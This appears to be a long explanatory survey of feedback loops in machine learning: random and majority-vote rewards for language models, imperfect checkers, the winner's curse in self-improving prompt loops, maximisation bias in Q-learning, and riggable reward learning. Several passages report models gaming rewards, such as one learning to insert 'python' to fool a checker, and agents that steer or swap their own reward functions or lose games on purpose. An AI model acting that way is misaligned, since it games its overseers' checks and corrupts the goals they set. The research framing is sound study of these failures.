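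Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to the training algorithm's limit on how much a single update can raise or lower a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20 per cent of the current probability. A token with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching the limit, but one with a probability of 0.02 reaches it at 0.024. The limit can therefore favour what the model already tends to do, even when the rewards are random. The Qwen model often reasons by writing computer code that it does not run, and this habit appears to help it with mathematics. During training on random rewards, the share of its answers that used code rose from 65 to over 90 per cent. Random rewards often failed to improve Llama and OLMo models.

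Other researchers attribute the gains to contamination, meaning the model had already seen the test during its original training. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B received the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem and correctly completed 54.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 3.8 per cent for a Llama model. On a new test that the Qwen model could not have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) builds on this explanation and investigates how uninformative rewards could make a model fall back on memorised answers.

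Neither explanation covers all the results. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that making a model more certain is not enough to improve it, and that random rewards can help even without contamination. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an early version of an OLMo-2 model with rewards decided by coin tosses. Each prompt was an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, followed by random text instead of the problem. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5 to as much as 68.5 per cent, and two other models, one of them a Llama, showed a similar pattern. The instruction alone apparently prompted useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforced.

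These findings weaken the case that a model learns from its own votes, but they do not refute it. The best evidence that votes matter comes from Tan and colleagues' arithmetic problems, which no model had seen before. On these problems, random rewards did not improve the model and often made it worse, while majority voting raised its accuracy from 41.5 to 57.4 per cent. Testing any claim about self-rewards therefore requires comparing them with random rewards on new problems, ideally with several families of models. Such comparisons are still uncommon. Gupta and Joshi's review includes 46 studies that trained a model, and 44 of them used one from the Qwen family.

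### Outside checks

The loop breaks if something other than the model's own answers determines which answer is rewarded. In the 40-to-30 example, if a checker accepts only the right answer, the same multiplication applies to the 30 per cent instead. One update then raises the probability of the right answer to 54 per cent and lowers that of the most common wrong answer to 26 per cent.

Running a program against a set of tests is such a check, and so is using Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a mathematical proof. Finding a proof or writing a program can be very hard, but checking one is often quick and mechanical. He and colleagues point out that these checks also don't become less reliable as the model changes, whereas a vote does because the model being trained supplies the answers being counted.

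A little outside checking can help a lot. Gupta and Joshi report a method that takes the majority answer and rewards it only if Lean can verify a proof of it. For one of the three models tested, the method averaged 35.40 over nine tests, compared with 35.56 for training on true answers. In another study, supplying the correct answers to 20 per cent of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

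Even a poor checker can help if it influences the choice of answer without deciding it. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a checking tool gives the answers it accepts extra weight in the vote, which can overturn a popular wrong answer. Gupta and Joshi note that only 25 to 39 per cent of the accepted answers were right, yet the method beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and test. When the researchers instead discarded every answer the tool rejected, the results got worse.

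A model can sometimes check its own answers if checking is much easier than solving. He et al. trained two small models on a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote a solution, then judged in a separate step whether it was correct. After about 200 steps, its judgements became less accurate as training began to exploit their weaknesses, but they then recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising throughout. The method depended on the model's ability to follow instructions. With the smaller base model, it worked with only one of two wordings of the checking instruction.

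This does not extend to every kind of problem. When Tan and colleagues used a language model's verdicts as the reward for competition mathematics, average accuracy fell from 25.7 to 13.4 per cent. Sums are easy to check, but judging a long mathematical argument can take much of the same skill as producing it.

### What the checks leave out

A checker's mistakes do the most damage when the model can learn to cause them. Gupta and Joshi found that random errors mostly slow training down. In one experiment, they reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions, and a Qwen model still reached 72.0 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 per cent when all the rewards were correct. In another, the checker wrongly accepted any answer that contained the word "python". The model learned to include it, and its real accuracy ended at 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent under a correct checker.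 Errors in votes are more like this than like random errors, because they favour the answers that the model already tends to give.

Program tests cover only the cases that someone thought to include. When researchers expanded the tests for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, to 80 times their original number, measured success rates fell by up to 29 per cent. In an audit of SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software repairs, an automated search found that 28.5 per cent of the sampled tasks had an incorrect repair that passed all the tests. Training on such tests rewards an incorrect program that passes as much as a correct one.

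Checkers of final answers do not examine the reasoning, so a model earns the full reward for a right answer reached by a faulty argument. They also reject many right answers written in an unexpected form. In one audit, four versions of the usual mathematical checkers accepted between 54 and 95 per cent of answers that were exactly equivalent to the correct one. Rejecting right answers slows learning and lowers the model's final performance, but it pushes the model towards error less directly than accepting wrong answers does.

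Lean leaves much less room for mistakes because it checks every step of a proof. But it certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, and a person or a model first has to translate the original problem into that statement. If the problem asks for a proof that every number of some kind has a property, but the formal statement requires only one such number to have it, a single example is a valid proof. The model is then rewarded for solving a much easier problem.

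## Why the changes a system keeps look better than they are

Even a checker that never makes a mistake gives a noisy estimate of a system's ability if it checks only a few answers. If a developer tests a single version, its score is still right on average. But if the developer tests several versions and keeps the one with the highest score, that score is biased upward, because a version with a lucky score is more likely to be chosen. This is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has often overestimated what the prize is worth.

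### Four equally good rewrites

Suppose a language model writes four new versions of its own instructions, all exactly as good as the original. A program scores all five versions on the same 16 questions. Each rewrite changes the result on about one question in ten, turning wrong answers into right ones as often as the reverse. The difference in score between a rewrite and the original then has a variance of 0.1 per question, so the measured difference over 16 questions has a standard deviation of √(0.1/16), or about 8 percentage points.

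The highest of four independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. The highest-scoring of four rewrites therefore appears about 8 points better than the original, even though nothing has improved. With 256 questions, the apparent gain is 2 points.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment even if every estimate is unbiased. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher, so its error (estimate minus true value) is at least as large. Because the estimates are unbiased and don't affect which option is truly best, the best option's error averages zero. The chosen option's error therefore averages zero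 or more.

The bias grows with the number of candidates, from 0.56 standard deviations for two equal options to 1.54 for ten. It shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the best one then usually wins on merit. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their original figures for this case, which overstated how quickly the bias shrinks. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the corrected bias is 0.54 rather than 0.22, even though the best option wins 73 per cent of the time.

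Errors that the candidates share also reduce the bias, because they raise or lower all the scores together. The four rewrites share one such error, since the program compares them all with the same original. If this shared error accounts for half the variance, the best rewrite appears about 6 points better instead of 8.

Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior expectation. If the true effects of rewrites vary around zero with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the measurement error is 8 points, the expected gain is 25/(25 + 64) of the measured gain. A measured gain of 8 points then becomes an expected gain of about 2. Ben-Haim objects that the decision maker needs a source for the prior.

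When the same prior and the same error apply to every candidate, this correction fixes the estimate of the winner's value but leaves the candidates' order unchanged. *Valuing Winners* (2026) likewise treats choosing the best option and estimating its value as separate aims, and finds that the right correction depends on which aim the decision maker has.

### Maximisation bias in Q-learning

Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, selects among noisy estimates every time it updates. It estimates the action values Q(s, a) introduced earlier. When the agent receives a reward r and reaches a new situation s′, the method moves its estimate towards the target

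r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum covers all the actions a′ available in s′. Suppose four actions in s′ are each worth 10, and their current estimates are 9.2, 9.7, 10.2 and 10.9. The estimates are right on average, but the target uses 10.9. The error passes into the estimate for the previous action, and from there it can enter the targets for still earlier ones. Researchers call this maximisation bias.

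*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) demonstrated the bias with roulette. The learner could place any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose about 5 cents on average, or stop playing and receive nothing. It updated its estimate for every action in each round. After 100,000 rounds, Q-learning valued every bet at more than $22. With a learning rate that fell more slowly, the figure was still about $9.60.

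The estimates rose so high because each bet leads back to the same table, which makes one round's overestimate part of the next round's target. If the highest estimate always exceeded the average by $1, and γ were 0.95 as in the experiment, the average overestimate b would settle at $19, the solution to b = 0.95(b + 1).

### Separating the choice from the valuation

Double Q-learning, van Hasselt's remedy, keeps two sets of estimates, A and B, and uses each new experience to update only one of them, chosen at random. To update A, it finds the action that A ranks highest in the new situation but takes that action's value from B. If an action ranks first in A by luck, that luck should not raise its value in B, because B learned from different experiences. In the roulette experiment, double Q-learning approached the true values much faster than ordinary Q-learning.

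Double Q-learning can also underestimate values. If two actions are worth 10 and 9, and estimator A picks the worse one 30 per cent of the time, the value taken from estimator B averages 9.7 instead of 10. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) adds that, with approximation errors, the method can have several approximate fixed points, or sets of values at which learning may settle.

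In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), van Hasselt, Guez and Silver looked for the same bias in DQN, a neural network that learned Atari games from the screen. DQN overestimated its future rewards in all 49 games they tested. The games are deterministic, so the network's own approximation errors were enough to cause the bias without any chance rewards.

Overestimating the value of actions does harm when the errors are uneven, because they can change which action ranks highest. DQN's errors were uneven, and in two games, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its scores fell as its estimates rose sharply. The researchers then used the current network to choose the action and an older copy to estimate that action's value. On a scale where random play is 0 and a human tester is 100, this raised the median score from 93.5 to 114.7, although scores in some games fell. The two copies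 share much of their history, so their errors are not independent. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the method as only a partial fix.

### Acting on an overestimate

An agent that chooses its own actions tends to test and correct its overestimates, but not its underestimates. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) describes this as self-correction, which an agent learning from a fixed dataset lacks. The correction can be slow, as in the roulette and Atari examples, because the learning target combines each new reward with an old overestimate.

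In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from existing records. A hospital might use it to develop a treatment policy without experimenting on patients. If no doctor in the records ever gave a certain drug at a certain stage of an illness, the network still estimates a value for that action by extrapolating from other cases, and the estimate may be far too high. If it is, the training target will use it, because the target takes the highest value among the possible actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the error then spreads backwards through the targets for earlier decisions. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that no new actions and rewards arrive to correct it. The error can also reinforce itself, because raising the value of similar actions may raise the value of the untried one too.

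This resembles the failure of the passive network in the tandem experiments, which could not test the actions it overrated. But part of the problem comes from reusing data. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) compared two kinds of value estimate for a simulated running robot. The estimates used to choose the policy were too high. Estimates trained from scratch on independent data did not have that bias, though they also became less accurate as the policy moved away from the recorded behaviour.

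According to *SMAC* (2026), most offline methods keep the policy close to the recorded actions, exclude unseen actions from the targets, or lower the values of unseen actions. All three approaches guard against false optimism but risk rejecting a good action that nobody recorded.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Many systems now improve themselves by proposing a change to their instructions, tools or code, testing it on a small set of tasks, and keeping it if the score goes up. Hu and Tang (2026) measured how far such scores can be trusted in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. Their main experiments used two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, each starting from a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 generations, the model received its current instruction and four of its mistakes, then wrote four rewrites.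 The program adopted the best rewrite if it beat the current instruction on a selection set that stayed the same throughout the run. Hu and Tang measured the real effect on another 600 items that played no part in selection.

The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types) and GSM8K (school mathematics). In runs that scored every rewrite on the 600 items, the first rewrites often helped, at least on TREC. After that, only 4 to 39 per cent of rewrites improved on the current instruction, and on average they lowered the score by 0.2 to 13.5 points, depending on the model and task.

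The winner's curse is worse when most proposals are harmful, because a harmful change is accepted only when measurement error makes it look beneficial. Suppose a rewrite lowers true performance by 8 points and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 8. The rewrite appears to be an improvement only 16 per cent of the time. In those cases the error averages about 12 points, so the program records an average gain of about 4 points instead of a loss of 8.

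Hu and Tang then ran a larger study, with eight runs for each combination of model, task and selection rule. The table shows the results of the simple keep-if-better rule, in percentage points.

| Model and task | Real gain, 16 selection items | Real gain, 256 selection items | Excess of final score over held-out accuracy, 16 items | Same excess, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
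| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. On Banking77, the score on the 16 items rose by 12.5 points over the run while real accuracy fell slightly.

The researchers had registered five hypotheses before the runs began. The best supported was that a larger selection set would reduce the excess. The reduction was statistically significant in three of the four settings and narrowly missed significance on Banking77. The prediction that a larger set would also bring larger real gains held for both models on TREC but failed on GSM8K. Another hypothesis, suggested by earlier trial runs, was that selection on 16 items would make the Banking77 instruction worse than the original, but the loss of 0.6 points could easily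 have been chance. The remaining two hypotheses, about stricter rules for accepting changes, both failed.

The false gains also appeared with a stronger model and a competent starting instruction. When the newer Qwen3.5-4B was tested this way, with 16 TREC items used for selection, the average apparent gain was 14.8 points, but real accuracy fell by 1.5 points. Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, a widely used program for improving instructions. With 16 validation items, its apparent gain on TREC was 38.8 points, about twice the real gain of 19.2.

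In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied the harness, meaning the prompts, tools and control code around a language model. They criticise earlier work for improving a harness on the same tasks used for its final score. On a set of 89 command-line tasks, three models averaged 67.6 per cent with the original harness and 69.7 per cent with the evolved one. When tests were used to pick out any successful attempt, five tries with the original harness solved 82.0 per cent of the tasks, against 79.0 per cent for the evolved one. Much of the apparent progress had come from making more attempts. Revising the harness helped more in long games, which give detailed feedback during play. On the game benchmark ARC-AGI-3, tailoring the harness to each game beat repeated attempts with a fixed harness by 80 per cent.

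### Stricter rules for accepting a change

If luck explains many accepted changes, a higher bar should help. Hu and Tang's calibrated rule derives the bar from an earlier pilot run. In its simplest form, with independent errors, it accepts a change only if the measured gain exceeds

−μe²/s²,

where μ is the average true effect of a rewrite, s is the spread of the true effects and e is the standard deviation of the measurement error. If the average rewrite loses 7 points, the spread is 7 and the error is 8, the bar is about 9 points. Keep-if-better sets the bar at zero, which is right only if the average rewrite does no harm.

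On single decisions with 16 fresh items, the calibrated rule did 0.77 points better than keep-if-better, mainly because it accepted a change in 8 per cent of cases instead of 44 per cent. Over whole runs with a reused set of 16 items, it ended 2.1 points worse on average, which could be chance, but it was significantly worse on GSM8K. Another rule chose the best rewrite on half of the items and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. It ended 1.6 points below keep-if-better, which could also be chance. A conventional significance test did much worse on TREC, losing 7.4 points with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger. With only 16 items, even a rewrite that is a real improvement seldom passes such a test.

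In *PACE*, Shawn (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about strict tests. The method starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets half of its holdings on each item where the new and old versions get different results. It accepts the change if the holdings reach 20 units. If the new version is no better, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5 per cent, however often the program checks.

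Shawn tested this on small Qwen models with 40 selection items. In one experiment, he planted a harmful instruction whose removal would bring a large gain. Keep-if-better found the gain, but 30 to 42 per cent of the changes it accepted brought no improvement on separate questions. PACE accepted only the real improvement. When no large gain was available, keep-if-better still accepted 13 to 21 useless or nearly useless changes per run, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points.

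The planted gain was unusually easy to detect, which favours a strict test. Hu and Tang's loops had to find smaller improvements, and a strict test rejects many of these along with bad rewrites that scored well by luck. On 16 items, PACE could accept a rewrite only if it had at least eight more wins than losses. Its 5 per cent guarantee applies only to one fixed candidate on fresh items, so it does not hold when a program first picks the best of four rewrites or keeps reusing the same items. The decline that Shawn observed without real improvements did not recur in Hu and Tang's registered runs.

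### A lucky incumbent

Reusing the selection set can also cause what Hu and Tang call lock-in. Once a rewrite wins, it keeps its lucky score, and later rewrites have to beat that score. Suppose the winner's true accuracy is 70 per cent but it scored 84 per cent on the selection set. A new rewrite that scores 75 per cent, matching its true accuracy, loses by 9 points, so the program rejects it even though it is 5 points more accurate.

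The new rewrite may need less real improvement to replace the incumbent than this example implies. It is a revision of the incumbent and is scored on the same items, so some of the same luck may raise its score. If its score were also 14 points above its true accuracy, the program would compare the two correctly.

Some of the measurements fit the lock-in account. With 16 items, the incumbent's excess score averaged 7.6 points in the first three generations and 13.6 in the last ten. Changes accepted against an incumbent that had already won on the same items overstated their gains by 5.2 points, compared with 9.7 for fresh items in Hu and Tang's model. A high bar would make the overstatement smaller in this way, because an accepted change adds to it only if luck raised its score more than its predecessor's.

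Hu and Tang did not isolate the causal effect of lock-in, and it is unclear whether lock-in prevented any real improvements in their systems. About 14 per cent of late rewrites scored less than 1.8 points above the incumbent, and the program accepted almost none of them. Differences that small are within the error of the 600-item test, so these rewrites may not have been better.

Lock-in may also protect a system when most rewrites are harmful. In one exploratory comparison on TREC, with three runs per condition, the program drew 64 new selection items in every generation, which removed the incumbent's advantage. It accepted twice as many changes but ended with a smaller real gain, 14.4 points instead of 21.3. The fresh-item runs also had fewer valid rewrites to choose from, so the comparison is inconclusive.

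### What fresh items correct

Testing on fresh items corrects overstated estimates of how much a system has improved. Hu and Tang scored only the first and the current instruction on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. For loops with 16 selection items, this removed an average overstatement of 10.8 points. It took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the loop had already used to choose rewrites. A single estimate was still typically off by 5.7 points, nearly as much as the average real gain of 6.2, and measuring a gain of a few points would take several hundred items.

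Such an audit leaves the system itself unchanged. A developer has to improve the selection to get a better final instruction, and no method that Hu and Tang tried did this consistently. Using 256 selection items instead of 16 helped on TREC but requires 16 times as much testing per rewrite. With GEPA, the larger set brought no detectable real gain at an equal budget, because the smaller set allowed about ten times as many candidates. Shrinking each measured gain according to the loop's own records needs no extra tests and removed most of the average overstatement, but in individual settings the corrected figure ranged from 8.5 points too low to 5.8 points too high.

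The audit scores stay unbiased only as long as nobody uses them to choose which result to report. If a developer ran four loops that produced equally good systems, audited each system on its own 64 items and published the best result, the winner's curse would return, and the published gain would be about 6 points too high.

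## Reward functions that the learner can influence

Some systems have to learn what counts as success while they are acting, so their actions affect what they learn about the goal. By contrast, a model that rewrites its own instructions may misjudge its progress, but its goal stays the same, because an answer that was correct in the first round is still correct in the last.

Designers choose this arrangement because good reward functions are hard to write by hand. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, describe how a designer usually starts with a simple reward, sees the agent find an easy behaviour that scores well but isn't what the designer wanted, and then adds more requirements. It can be easier to let the agent learn the reward function from people's answers and corrections. If this learning continues while the agent acts, people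 can correct the reward when the agent finds an exploit. But the agent may also be able to influence their answers, or choose whom to ask and when, like the video service that sends its satisfaction survey after comedies.

### A child who asks one parent

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the problem with a child who will become either a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent which to become and treats the answer as final. Success as a banker is easier, so the child gets a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor".

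Whether the child is learning or choosing depends on how each parent would answer. The child's prior is the probability it assigns to each combination of their answers before asking.

| Child's prior | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Type of learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
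| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

If the parents agree, the right career is already fixed, and asking either one reveals it. If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the child cannot improve its chances of getting a particular career by choosing which parent to ask, but that choice still determines the career whenever the parents disagree. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it can choose its career by deciding whom to ask.

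A process can be riggable even when the answers are uncertain. If the mother would say "banker" with probability 0.6 and the father with probability 0.5, the child expects a reward of 6.4 from asking her and 5.5 from asking him.

### The formal conditions

In the general version, an agent with policy π acts in an unknown environment μ and has a prior ξ over environments. A complete history h contains all its actions and observations. The learning process ρ gives the probability of each reward function R after each complete history.

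A process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on the environment, so that the agent's actions can only help it find out which environment it is in. There must be a rule η that gives the probability of each reward function in each environment, such that

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ).

A process is unriggable if the agent cannot change the expected reward function. Let e(h) be the average of the reward functions after history h, weighted by their probabilities. From any partial history h′, the sum

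Σ_h P(h | h′, π, ξ) e(h)

must be the same for every policy π. If it is not, the process is riggable. In the first two rows of the table, the sum is half the banker reward plus half the doctor reward, whichever parent the child asks. In the third row, it is the whole banker reward if the child asks the mother and the whole doctor reward if it asks the father.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. An agent that updates by Bayes' rule can choose which evidence to collect, but its expected belief after seeing the evidence always equals its belief beforehand.

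The second row shows that the reverse is not true. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who asks the mother becomes certain of banking, and one who asks the father becomes certain of medicine. If a fact about the environment settled the right career, it would have to be both, but no rule η can give both answers for the same environment.

Armstrong and colleagues also proved a partial converse. For any unriggable process, over a large enough set of environments, there is an uninfluenceable process with the same expected reward function after every history, and so the same best behaviour. But its reward functions can be very odd. To match the second row, the right goal when both parents say "banker" would be one and a half times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward. An unriggable agent therefore acts as if it were learning about a fixed goal, but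 its designers might not recognise that goal.

### Manipulation of an unriggable process

In a second example, an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss decides which side it plays. If it plays white, it gets a reward of 1 when white wins and 0 otherwise. If it plays black, the rewards are the other way round. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides.

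Each reward function has a probability of one half with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. After the swap, however, the agent earns its reward by losing. If it would win half its games against an equal opponent but could lose nearly all of them on purpose, swapping raises its expected reward from about 0.5 to almost 1. Unriggability depends only on the average reward function, which the swap leaves unchanged even though it changes which reward function goes with which side.

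A riggable process can even lead an agent to choose an action that is worse under every possible reward function. Suppose the mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under either reward function. Asking her then gives 9 instead of 10 under the banker reward function, and 0 instead of 1 under the doctor reward function. The agent asks her anyway, because it compares the 9 it would get as a banker with the 1 it would get as a doctor.

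The cause is the way the agent calculates the value of a policy,

V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R(h).

This formula scores each future by the reward function that the agent would have learned in that future, so futures in which it learns an easily satisfied reward function score well. Armstrong and colleagues proved that an agent with an unriggable learning process never makes a choice that is certain to be worse under every reward function it might learn. Every riggable process leads to such a choice under some relabelling of its reward functions.

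### Pointless questions and avoided answers

The researchers tested these predictions with Q-learning in a small grid. The father is one step west of the agent's starting point and the mother two steps east. One step north is a pile of money, worth 10 to a banker, and one step south is a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. If the agent has asked nobody, its reward function is an equal mixture of the banker's and the doctor's.

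They defined the correct career as the one the mother would name, and compared two agents. The standard agent takes its reward function from whichever parent it asks first. The counterfactual agent uses the reward function it would have learned by going straight to the mother, whether or not it does so.

| Prior | What the standard agent does | Reward it expects | Its reward by the correct standard | Counterfactual agent's reward |
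|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

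In the first row, the standard agent takes four extra steps to get an answer that its prior already contains, because only receiving the answer gives it the full banker reward. In the second, it avoids asking because an answer would replace its mixed reward function with the doctor's, and its expected reward would fall from 4.9 to 0.7. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer. He disagrees with the mother half the time, and the agent then earns −0.3 by the correct standard.

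### The counterfactual remedy and its cost

The counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Designers choose a default policy and define the correct reward function as the one the agent would have learned by following that policy. In symbols, with π₀ as the default policy,

P(R | η, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) P(R | h, ρ).

The right-hand side does not depend on what the agent actually does, so the agent gains nothing by steering the process.

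Armstrong and colleagues use instructions in an envelope to explain how an agent can influence its own goal. An agent that must maximise the reward someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago cannot influence the goal, but one that must maximise whatever the envelope contains an hour from now can write in an easy goal itself. The problem disappears if the goal is what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but that message provides no information about what a person would have written.

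This certainty requires a lot of work in advance, because the designers have to fix the default policy and define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a computer. They also lose much of the benefit of learning the reward function during operation, since any process that people can modify as it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether some compromise could be almost unriggable but easier to specify and change. The agent may also have to estimate an answer that nobody ever gives. In the grid, it can walk to the mother and ask, but it cannot observe what would have happened if nobody had switched it on.

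### Preference data written by the policy

Developers of language models often learn a reward function from people's preferences. The language model, which is the policy here, writes two answers to a prompt, and a person picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It usually gives each answer a score r and estimates the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as

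1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to write answers with higher scores. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Because the policy writes the answers, the reward model gets direct evidence only about the kinds of answer the policy produces. If the policy uses a certain style in one answer out of 1,000, only about two of every 1,000 comparisons will include it. If the style happens to lose both comparisons, the reward model may give it a low score, and further training would then make the style even rarer, as in the hot stove effect.

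Retraining the reward model on fresh samples corrects its overestimates more reliably than its underestimates, because people keep seeing the styles it overrates and can reject them.

This process would be uninfluenceable if people's preferences were fixed and the reward model updated perfectly by Bayes' rule. The policy would then affect which preferences the reward model learned about, but it could not shift the expected result. Real reward models don't learn this way. If they are subject to the hot stove effect, the policy's choice of samples changes the expected result, which makes the process riggable. The policy's answers may also change people's preferences, and with majority-vote rewards, those answers determine which answers are rewarded.

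A riggable process does not always give the policy an incentive to rig it. In the grid, one episode includes both the question and the reward that depends on the answer, so Q-learning can learn which questions lead to higher reward. In ordinary preference training, the current reward model scores the policy's answers, and the score does not depend on how those answers will affect the next reward model. The answers still shape the next reward model, but training does not favour them for doing so.

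### Retraining the reward model

The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) warns that if the reward model is kept fixed, the policy's answers gradually come to differ from those the reward model learned from, which can make the scores inaccurate or easier to exploit. It recommends testing the policy with measures other than the reward model used in training.

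Several recent methods therefore update the reward model during training. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) alternates between updating the reward model and the policy, using a simulator in place of the people who compare answers. This outperformed both offline RLHF and updating the policy directly from preferences without a reward model. Even with fresh data, the performance of earlier online methods fell sharply after a certain number of batches, and the new method needed an extra adjustment, an "affirmative nudge", to do well.

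*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) applies the same idea to a model that scores written critiques. A scorer trained on early critiques may be inaccurate on later ones, so the method updates it in each round before using its scores.

New samples can also be unbalanced. As a policy improves, it makes fewer mistakes for the reward model to learn from. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) compensates by giving more weight to the rarer outcome. If the expected success rate on a problem is 90 per cent, each right answer counts 0.1 and each wrong answer 0.9. If 90 of 100 answers are right, the right answers and the wrong answers then each have a total weight of 9. Like inverse propensity weighting, this cannot help if one outcome never occurs.

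A mistake may also disappear from the latest samples and return later. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) addresses this problem in a setting where a student model learns to imitate a teacher model and a reward model learns to tell their answers apart. A reward model trained only on the student's latest answers can forget kinds of failure that it saw earlier, so the method mixes in comparisons from a stored pool. The old answers add only what earlier versions of the student wrote, but the teacher's answers can show good responses that the student has never produced.

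Research on the long-term effects is recent. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found no earlier systematic study of whether policies keep exploiting reward models when developers repeat the whole RLHF cycle.

### Reward models that respond to writing style

A reward model could also favour the writing style of particular language models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for this in *One Bias After Another*, using 4,800 answers that various language models wrote in response to 2,400 prompts. They calculated each answer's probability under each of ten language models, then compared each figure with the median for the others. A high result means the answer is more typical of that language model than of the rest.

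All five reward models' scores correlated with these measures of style. The average size of the correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.12 across the reward models. For individual language models it was sometimes between 0.2 and 0.4, positive or negative, so the reward models penalised some styles and favoured others. Squaring the correlations suggests that style accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in the ranking of answers on average, and 4 to 16 per cent for the language models with the strongest effects.

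Fein and colleagues conclude that style biases the rewards. Part of the correlation could instead reflect quality, since answers typical of a better language model may be better.

Fein and colleagues demonstrated only one link of a possible loop. They measured finished reward models and did not examine whether policies learn the biases during training. The loop would be complete only if a policy trained with such a reward model adopted the favoured style, its answers entered the next preference dataset, and the next reward model favoured that style more strongly as a result.

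Some of the other links are plausible. Models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families are heavily represented in widely used preference datasets. Fein and colleagues also cite Malik and colleagues, who found that reward models rank answers from their own base model's family slightly higher, and that training works better when the policy and the reward model share a base model.

The history of length bias shows that such a loop need not keep growing. The oldest of the five reward models preferred long answers. Developers of the newer models selected training data to remove this preference, and several of those models penalised long answers instead, sometimes choosing a short wrong answer over a long right one. Developers can easily measure length, but they might not notice a preference for one model's style. Fein and colleagues also reduced length bias with a simple correction to a reward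 model's internal activity, but they class style bias among those that are harder to correct this way.

### Early rewards and later experience

An agent may influence what it comes to value even when its reward function is fixed. This idea is central to shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, explains that they regard human values as "shards", influences on decision-making that are formed by past rewards and activated by particular situations. For example, if a person finds a friend's smile rewarding, the thoughts that led to their meeting become stronger, and the person becomes more likely to seek the friend's company again.

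David Udell describes the loop in his overview *Shard Theory* (2022). A baby gets a lollipop into its mouth by chance, and the taste of sugar strengthens whatever its brain was doing just before, including a response to a bright red disc. The next time the baby sees a red lollipop, this response makes it reach out. It tastes sugar again, and the response gets stronger.

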